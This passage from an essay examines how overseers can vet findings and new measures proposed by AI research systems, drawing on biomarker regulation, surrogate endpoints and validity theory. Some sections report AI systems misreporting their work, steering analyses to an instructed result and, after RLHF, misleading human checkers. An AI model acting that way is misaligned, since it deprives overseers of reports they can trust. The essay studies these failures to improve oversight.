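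Anthropic could get better evidence by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre's team shared anything, although failure might only mean that the older model was less capable. It could also insert invented repeats beside other enzymes and count how many the agents report. Success would show that the agents can find such patterns without prior knowledge, but not that they found this one without it.

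### Noticing a pattern and finding its function

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" regardless of who made the finding first. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

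Nobody knows what ART does. In laboratory tests, infected bacteria copied the repeats into distinct RNA molecules, which suggests that the repeats have some role. But the technical report acknowledges that the enzyme has not been shown to be active, so the comparison with CRISPR rests on the layout of the DNA. Much like "mechanistic" in Kosmos's ranking score, "CRISPR-like" suggests a function that nobody has measured.

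Biologists first noticed CRISPR itself as an unusual repeat, long before anyone edited genes with it, which supports Anthropic's case. Narrowing 200,000 enzymes to 20 reports is also useful, and Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the result "genuinely intriguing". But CRISPR is one famous success, and nobody has counted the unusual repeats that led nowhere. An overseer can accept that the pattern exists while treating its function as an open question.

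### What Co-Scientist had already been given

Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how drug resistance spreads that matched José Penadés's unpublished one, which raised similar suspicions. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

The later argument was about published work. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which showed that the mobile pieces of DNA in question spread by taking tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought the DNA could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The team's unpublished discovery was that the DNA can also pick up tails outside the cell, which helps it reach new species. Penadés agreed that everything needed for the answer had already been published in separate pieces, and credited the system with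 putting them together.

Putting them together may still have been valuable, because the specialists had believed in a limit that turned out not to exist, and a system that ignored the limit could reach the answer faster. But Co-Scientist's matching explanation adds little evidence, because the system started from the team's own paper. The support for the explanation comes from the laboratory experiments.

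Other evidence suggests that AI research systems usually stay close to what they are given. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas from sets of five published papers. The ideas had an average distance of 0.322 from their starting papers, where a higher number means a greater difference in meaning, compared with 0.410 for later papers that people wrote citing the same work. The Co-Scientist design scored 0.328, although Tang and Yang ran it with models other than the one Google uses. Distance doesn't measure quality, and people who publish follow-up papers have had time to run experiments. Even so, when a system's idea matches an expert's, an overseer should first check whether both started from the same papers.

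### How many findings survive

CodeScientist, a system that invents and runs experiments on AI agents, has had unusually thorough outside checking. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran 50 ideas five times each, and the system reported 19 discoveries. After outside review of the papers, checks of the code and attempted replications, 6 of the 19 were judged at least minimally sound and new in some small way.

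That is 32 per cent, and with so few discoveries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 54 per cent. People also helped by selecting the ideas and commenting on them. Without the comments, about a third fewer discoveries would have passed. The main language model dates from 2024, so current systems may do better.

The 250 runs cost an average of $4.23 each, about $1,060 in total, or less than $180 for each discovery that survived. This excludes the time people spent checking the discoveries. A laboratory could easily afford ten times as many runs, but it would then have about 190 discoveries to check.

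Survival rates from other systems measure different things. Individual statements from Kosmos held up more often than CodeScientist's discoveries, but a finding may depend on many statements. Nusrat and Nusrat compared three Kosmos proposals with random genes and considered only one well supported. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, 26.7 per cent of the proteins designed by one Claude model and 22.6 per cent of those designed by another bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. The protein figures are the easiest to interpret because a protein either binds or doesn't, whatever its designer argues. No comparable survival rate seems to exist for newly proposed constructs.

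### What a report can leave out

Jansen and colleagues found that the claims in CodeScientist's papers could differ greatly from what its code did, and a reviewer who read only the paper could not have known. They also warn that language models used as reviewers may agree poorly with people and be swayed by fluent writing and attractive layout.

An agent can also mislead readers through its choice of analysis, even if it describes that analysis accurately. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relation. The agents could vary which people they included, which factors they adjusted for and how they calculated the symptom score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend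 their choices.

Both agents got the result they were told to get. Agent B reported its result per unit of vitamin D and agent A per ten units, which makes them hard to compare. Per ten units, the changes in a symptom score that runs from 0 to 27 are:

| | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but agent B's interval includes agent A's estimate. Agent B's analysis was less than half as precise, too imprecise to distinguish a small effect from none. The effect is tiny in either case. Someone reading only "significant" in one report and "no association" in the other would miss all this.

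The experiment shows how easily an agent can produce a chosen answer when told to. It doesn't measure how often agents do so without being told. But "find evidence that recovery reserve predicts complications" is an ordinary request for a hospital to make, and it resembles the instruction to agent A.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Having several AI systems review each claim helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Using more accurate models as reviewers may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining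 ones more likely to be shared.

Reviewers that make the same mistakes let through more unsound claims than would be expected from their individual error rates. An overseer can measure this overlap by giving the reviewers claims with known faults and recording which faults they all miss.

The AI-generated ideas in Tang and Yang's study show a similar overlap. The average difference between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for papers written by people. Between ideas from different language models it was 0.570, so changing the model closed only about a third of the gap with human papers. Language models that rarely propose different hypotheses may also rarely raise different objections when they act as reviewers.

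The same model can be both the subject of an experiment and its judge. One CodeScientist plan tested whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy when it predicts what will happen in a text-based game. It used GPT-4o-mini for every step, including marking the predictions. If the model gets a rule of the game wrong, it may make a confident wrong prediction and then mark it correct. Four of the five runs supported the hypothesis, but repeating the experiment would not expose this fault, because every run would contain it. A person had suggested marking with a model because simple text matching rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a person had marked a sample, the experiment would have kept that benefit and revealed the errors.

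A persuasive case can also mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training models on human approval made their answers more convincing but not more often correct. People with a few minutes to check each answer approved wrong ones more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. Experts with more time would probably do better, but overseers with many AI reports to review may not have that time.

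### Separating the tester from the proposer

The best evidence for using a separate tester comes from cases like CodeScientist, where outside checks removed 13 of 19 reported discoveries. The tester also needs separate incentives, because a second team paid for successful products may overlook the same faults. For recovery reserve, the tester could be a hospital that gains nothing if the score works and that writes its own code from the definition.

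Evidence from medicine supports fixing predictions in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop. When an AI system makes the predictions, someone other than the system should hold them, as with sealed test data.

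Complete logs have already helped in the ART dispute, where the session transcripts provide evidence about how Claude noticed the repeats. They would be more useful if they also listed every document the system was given or retrieved. Such a list would have answered the main question about Co-Scientist. Logs don't show what a model learned in training, so an overseer also needs the developer's records of the training data and someone outside the company who is allowed to inspect them.

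Replication is most informative when the people doing it have not read the system's case. They need the definition and suitable data, but not the expected result. This guards against both persuasion and copied code. Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of mug shots partly did this, since the people who named the network's features had no findings to copy. Mestre's drafts could do the same for ART if they predate Anthropic's search and describe the same repeats, because they would show that people noticed the pattern without having read the agents' report. Beyond such cases, there is little direct evidence of how much blind replication improves judgements about AI findings, and it requires somebody to do the work again.

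### Searching first for ways a claim could fail

Fa and Culjak propose that agents should spend their effort trying to break a claim before publication. Researchers have always known to look for rival explanations, but each extra check used to take time away from the next paper. An agent can run such checks with almost no time or expense, so researchers now have little excuse for skipping them. Under the proposal, a result based on existing data is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a package of code that reviewers' own agents could attack, and claims without experimental confirmation would remain hypotheses.

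The best evidence that agents can do this comes from POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues built in 2025. It works out what else should be true if a hypothesis is true, and tests each consequence in existing data. Each test gives a p-value, which POPPER converts to an *e-value*, a number that would average no more than 1 if the consequence were false. One standard conversion is:

e = 1 / (2√p)

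A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5. The system multiplies the e-values of successive tests, here to 12.5, and can accept the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. A test with a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71 and lowers the product. If the product includes every test, it will reach 20 by chance at most 5 per cent of the time, however many tests the agent runs.

Fa and Culjak report that POPPER judged hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. Its guarantee covers only errors due to chance. In one of its false positives, the agent found a real statistical association between genetic variation and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and wrongly took this as evidence of regulation. POPPER also doesn't run physical experiments. If the hospital's reading schedule produces the recovery reserve scores,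 a hundred tests on the same records could all wrongly support the construct.

Fa and Culjak want the agent that wrote the analysis to criticise it as well. This again puts one system in every role, and an agent that overlooked a fault while writing may overlook it again while criticising. It could also choose attacks that its claim will easily survive. A different system, or a person who knows how the data were collected, should choose at least some of the attacks.

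In their own experiment, Agent B had instructions to find no relation, much as an adversarial critic might, and it succeeded by using an imprecise analysis. A critic rewarded for breaking claims could dismiss real constructs in the same way. An overseer should therefore count a failed test against a construct only if the test was precise enough to detect the predicted effect. Overseers should also test the critic on claims already known to be true or false, as they would any acceptance test.

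## Deciding what a construct may be used for

An overseer never accepts a construct in general, only for some use, and uses differ in how much evidence they need. Acting on a construct is worthwhile, on average, if:

probability that the construct is real > loss if it is not / (gain if it is + loss if it is not)

Suppose an experiment would save a laboratory 19 months if a construct is real and waste one month if it is not. The experiment is worth running if the probability that the construct is real is above 5 per cent. Now suppose doctors would use the same construct to decide how to treat patients. If it is real, each patient goes home a day earlier, and if not, side effects keep each patient in hospital three days longer. The treatment is worth giving only if the probability is above 75 per cent. In the invented example of three acceptance tests, a construct that had passed two of them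 had a 43 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify the experiment but not the treatment.

The formula still makes the problem look easier than it is, because a construct can be real and predict death yet mislead the doctors who act on it.

### Premature heartbeats

People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

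Every patient first took one of three drugs. The drug suppressed abnormal heartbeats in 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited by March 1989, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to receive either active drug or a placebo. So everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment by this measure.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients and 26 among 743:

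| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart-related causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

A doctor with 20 such patients on these drugs would have seen about one extra death in ten months, and might well have blamed the original heart attack. Fainting, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo, so they would not have warned the doctor either. The harm became clear only when deaths were compared with those in the placebo group.

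The trial did not show that premature beats were a bad predictor. It showed that suppressing them with these two drugs killed people.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming told a meeting recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and gave several reasons.

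The measure may predict the outcome without helping to cause it. Pregnant women with HIV who have fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. But raising the mother's count with a drug late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission.

A disease may also cause harm through several mechanisms, only one of which the measure reflects. A drug can then improve the measure without affecting the others. A drug can also help patients without improving the measure. Researchers testing gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder had planned to judge it by how well the children's cells killed bacteria. They ran a longer trial instead, and the drug reduced serious infections by 70 per cent without changing bacterial killing. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have rejected a treatment that worked.

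Or the drug may affect the outcome in a way unrelated to the measure. Fleming puts the arrhythmia drugs in this group, although the investigators reported that they did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

In one of Fleming's examples, a convincing association gave the wrong prediction about a treatment. Among patients with kidney failure, each 10-point rise in haematocrit, the percentage of the blood made up of red cells, was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. A high dose of one drug raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so the association implied that deaths would fall by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30 per cent. The association probably held because healthier patients respond better to the drug, so it could not be used to predict the effect of a higher dose.

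This mismatch is common. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that proposed surrogates usually predict individual patients' outcomes well, but less often predict the effects of treatments well. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for the worst case, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

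The remedy is to compare effects across many trials. In 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer, the more a treatment delayed recurrence, the more it prolonged life. But recurrence comes so late in the disease that using it as a surrogate saves researchers little time, and Fleming concludes that surrogates tend to work best where people need them least. No such trials exist for a new construct. An AI agent that searches hospital records for predictors of death will find many variables like haematocrit, and it can't learn from the records alone which ones are safe to treat.

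### The FDA's biomarker programme

Medicine already has a procedure for approving a measure for one stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a Biomarker Qualification Program since 2007, and Congress formalised it in 2016. A *biomarker* is a measurable characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* explains that the agency qualifies a biomarker only for a *context of use*, a statement of what drug developers may use it for. Any developer may then rely on it for that purpose.

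Applicants go through three stages. They first submit a letter of intent describing the biomarker, the need it meets, its context of use and how they will measure it. If the agency accepts the letter, they submit a qualification plan, which sets out the existing evidence, the gaps in it and how they will fill them. Finally, they submit the full package of evidence, which the agency uses to make its decision.

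The two main kinds of evidence are *analytical validation*, which shows that the test measures the characteristic accurately and repeatably, and *clinical validation*, which shows that the result gives doctors the information specified in the context of use. According to the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Program Submission Frequently Asked Questions*, published literature is sometimes enough, but applicants often need to supply more data of both kinds. Analytical validation alone could have exposed the fault in recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score, because taking the same patient's readings every eight hours instead of every four would have changed the score.

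The programme has approved very little. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had accepted 61 projects by July 2025. Of these, 30 had not got past the first stage and eight had been qualified, the latest in 2018. None of the eight was a surrogate endpoint. The agency took a median of six months to review letters, against a target of three, and a median of 13.4 months for the 12 letters submitted after it issued its final guidance in 2020. Applicants were also slow, taking a median of 32 months to write a qualification plan, or 47 for a surrogate endpoint. Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, which campaigns to reform the programme, but their figures come from the agency's database.

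Three more approvals followed in November and December 2025, bringing the total to 11, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue* (Moser, 2026) reports that one of them was the first surrogate endpoint, bone mineral density for osteoporosis. In May 2026 the FDA announced an "incubator" that will pool data on biomarkers from many sources, beginning with markers of kidney damage caused by drugs.

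### What the FDA has decided about AI

In late 2025 the FDA also qualified its first AI tool for drug development. The software scores fat, inflammation and scarring in images of liver biopsies from patients with a severe form of fatty liver disease (FDA, 2025). A pathologist looks at each image and accepts or rejects the score. The agency relied on studies in which pathologists using the software matched an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The process took more than five years. According to AgencyIQ's summary of a meeting, a former executive of the company said that part of the delay came from not understanding what the agency would accept as validation.

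This precedent is of limited help with new constructs, because the software fills in a scoring scale that pathologists already used. There is no expert consensus on a variable that an AI system has just invented. The agency also qualifies the biomarker rather than the method of measuring it, which makes sense for a protein that several laboratory tests can detect. But a variable that exists only as the output of one network is defined by that network, so retraining the network may produce a different variable under the same name.

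The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for assessing AI evidence, from stating the question to judging whether the model is adequate for its context of use. How much evidence the agency would expect depends on how far the decision rests on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of its examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials of a drug are, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium even though a badly filled vial could harm someone.

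The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed this guidance as a draft in June 2026. The guidance excludes drug discovery, where many new constructs will first appear. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and its European counterpart also released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about medicines.

AI-derived measures are reaching clinics by other routes. pharmaphorum's *FDA clears DeepHealth's AI tool for 3D mammograms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA authorised a tool that uses a 3D mammogram to estimate a person's risk of breast cancer over the next three, four and five years. Such a tool is easier to check than most constructs because doctors will know in five years who developed cancer. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as "bodily capacity to recover".

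### Whether consequences belong to validity

If people accept a measure for a use, the results of that use might count as evidence about the measure. Samuel Messick, whose work helped to found the argument-based account of validity, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that they do, because the meaning of a score includes what it implies people should do. He therefore included the consequences of acting on the score, intended or not, in the network of relations that defines the construct.

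Messick counted harm from using a measure against its validity only when a flaw in the measure caused the harm. Suppose a mathematics test has such wordy questions that weak readers get low marks even if they are good at mathematics. Any harm this does them is a problem of validity. If the test is accurate and some pupils do know less mathematics, the harm of sorting pupils by their marks is a problem of social policy.

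The objection is that even this version mixes truth with policy. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek separates what a score means from whether anyone should use it for a given purpose, and argues that evidence on one question cannot make up for missing evidence on the other. Good evidence that a biology exam covers the curriculum doesn't show that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail it. If that rule turned out to keep pupils in school, schools would still need separate evidence that the exam measures biology. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgement that Messick's definition calls for.

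Cizek allows an exception. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line very close to them. The men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work fast, and more men than women failed the test. The higher failure rate showed that the test depended on arm length as well as packing speed.

With that exception granted, the two positions are similar, since both treat a consequence as evidence about the measure when it can be traced to a fault in the measure. Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, had even treated the adequacy of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. Shepard (2016) defends the broader definition, arguing that people always design a test for some purpose and should therefore evaluate it for that purpose. This argument is persuasive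 for school exams, but an AI system may propose a construct before anyone has a purpose for it.

Cizek's separation is safer for an overseer because it stops people from rejecting a true finding they dislike or keeping a false one they find convenient. Suppose the hospital starts refusing operations to patients with low recovery reserve, and most of those refused are frail. If their scores are low because of the reading schedule on their wards, the overseer should correct or drop the score. If frail people really do recover badly, the score may be sound, and the hospital still has to decide whether refusing them is fair.

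### When a category changes the people in it

Using a construct can also change the thing it measures. The philosopher Ian Hacking called one form of this the *looping effect*. People change because they learn how others have classified them, or because doctors and institutions start treating them differently. The description then has to change to fit them.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it until the 1970s, when a few cases became famous. In 1980 American psychiatry's diagnostic manual listed it as a disorder, and thousands of diagnoses followed. By Hacking's account, the first of these patients had two or three personalities each, but within about a decade the average was 17. Therapists had learned to look for more personalities, patients had learned what the condition was like, and each new group of patients shaped the description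 that the next group encountered.

The diagnosis is still disputed. Sceptics think therapists' suggestions and publicity produced most of the symptoms. Defenders think severe childhood trauma causes the disorder and earlier doctors had missed it. The manual has kept it since 1994 under the name dissociative identity disorder. Hacking did not accuse the patients of pretending, and their distress was real on either view.

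Looping undermines the tests an overseer would normally trust most. A checklist of symptoms from the 1970s might fit patients in 1985 even better, because patients and therapists had learned it. Its success in new data would then partly reflect the category's popularity. A rise in diagnoses doesn't settle the dispute either, since sceptics and defenders both expect one once doctors know about the disorder. Records from before the category became known are better evidence, though doctors at the time may not have written down what later turned out to matter.

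Something similar could happen to recovery reserve even if patients never hear of it. Once "low reserve" is in a patient's notes, nurses may take readings more often after the next operation and notice the return to normal sooner, so the score rises even though the patient's body hasn't changed. Cautious doctors may also keep low scorers in hospital longer, which makes the agent's prediction come true. One safeguard would be to calculate the score for everyone but hide it from staff for a random half of patients. If low scores predict long stays only when staff can see them, the label is causing the longer stays.

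### Three grades of permission

Biomarker qualification is all or nothing within its context of use. For constructs that AI systems propose, overseers could instead grant permission in grades. The grades below are a proposal, not a description of what any agency does:

| Grade | Permitted use | Evidence needed first | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Choosing what to study next | A fixed definition that others can calculate | The research team |
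| Research measure | Comparing groups in studies, without affecting anyone's care | Success against null candidates, in new data from elsewhere, and beyond what existing measures predict | Researchers outside the proposing team |
| Decision tool | Influencing what happens to individuals, in one stated context | Evidence that decisions made with it turn out better than decisions without it | A body that answers for the harm |

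Kosmos's Mechanistic Ranking Score belongs in the first grade, which means a geneticist can use it to decide what to read first. The fragment-length marker for Alzheimer's disease, tested on 25 new people, has reached the second grade at most. A decision tool also needs separate permission for each use. For example, doctors could be permitted to use premature heartbeats to decide which patients to watch closely, but permission to suppress those beats would require trials that count deaths.

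The evidence required for the third grade must also depend on the stakes. Using recovery reserve to forecast empty beds also counts as a decision, but a wrong forecast does little harm, so by the reasoning in the FDA's draft guidance this use needs much less evidence than prescribing physiotherapy does.

Others have proposed grades for biomarkers in general. AgencyIQ mentions a plan for tiered qualification in a March 2026 report from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the FDA. Pink Sheet's *Tiered risk based approach could increase US FDA biomarker qualification utility* quotes a working group that thinks formal tiers may need new legislation. With grades, a promising measure could be of some use during the years it now spends waiting. But people may treat the lowest grade as an endorsement, and a company might advertise its score as "recognised" without saying for what. Printing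 the permitted use beside every score would help a little.

### Who decides, and when permission ends

Regulators currently decide on medical uses, often with advice from outside experts. For example, Kelly (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing* that in September 2026, advisers to the FDA backed a blood test that looks for many cancers at once, but advised against using it to replace the screening that medical guidelines recommend.

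Cizek's two questions are probably best answered by different people. Specialists are best placed to judge what a score means. Whether its errors are tolerable is partly a question of values, so the people those errors would harm should have a say. The developer of the AI system should supply evidence but have no vote. Regulators also need to watch their own AI tools, which could share the mistakes of the model that proposed a construct. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes a language model that helps the agency's staff summarise and write reports, and plans for AI agents to support reviews. Bilodeau adds that it is unclear who governs this work because several leaders, including the chief AI officer, have left.

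There is less precedent for taking permission away. Of the 61 biomarker projects that Collins and colleagues counted, applicants or the agency had ended four, all before qualification. Drug trials offer a better model, because investigators can agree in advance on which results would make them stop the trial.

An overseer could do the same for a construct by writing the triggers into the permission. A change of instrument, software or network, or a fall in accuracy below an agreed level, would suspend the permission until someone had repeated the tests. The FDA's draft guidance warns that models can get worse as new data become less like their training data. Evidence that an artefact explains the scores would end any use that depends on the construct being real. Permission could also expire after a fixed period, so that supporters have to justify renewing it without critics first having to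 prove harm.

At least one trigger has to be an outcome that matters in itself. Anyone monitoring the arrhythmia drugs by their effect on premature beats would have seen only success. Detecting a worse outcome also requires a comparison group, which disappears once everyone uses the construct. A hospital that remains unsure about the construct might therefore keep making some decisions without it.

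A construct can be withdrawn from some uses and kept for others. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators dropped encainide and flecainide but went on testing the third drug, moricizine, in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, though they later stopped that part early too. Recovery reserve could likewise be withdrawn from prescribing physiotherapy but kept for forecasting demand for beds. Somebody also has to mark the old scores in patients' notes as withdrawn, or the next AI system to analyze those records may learn from them.
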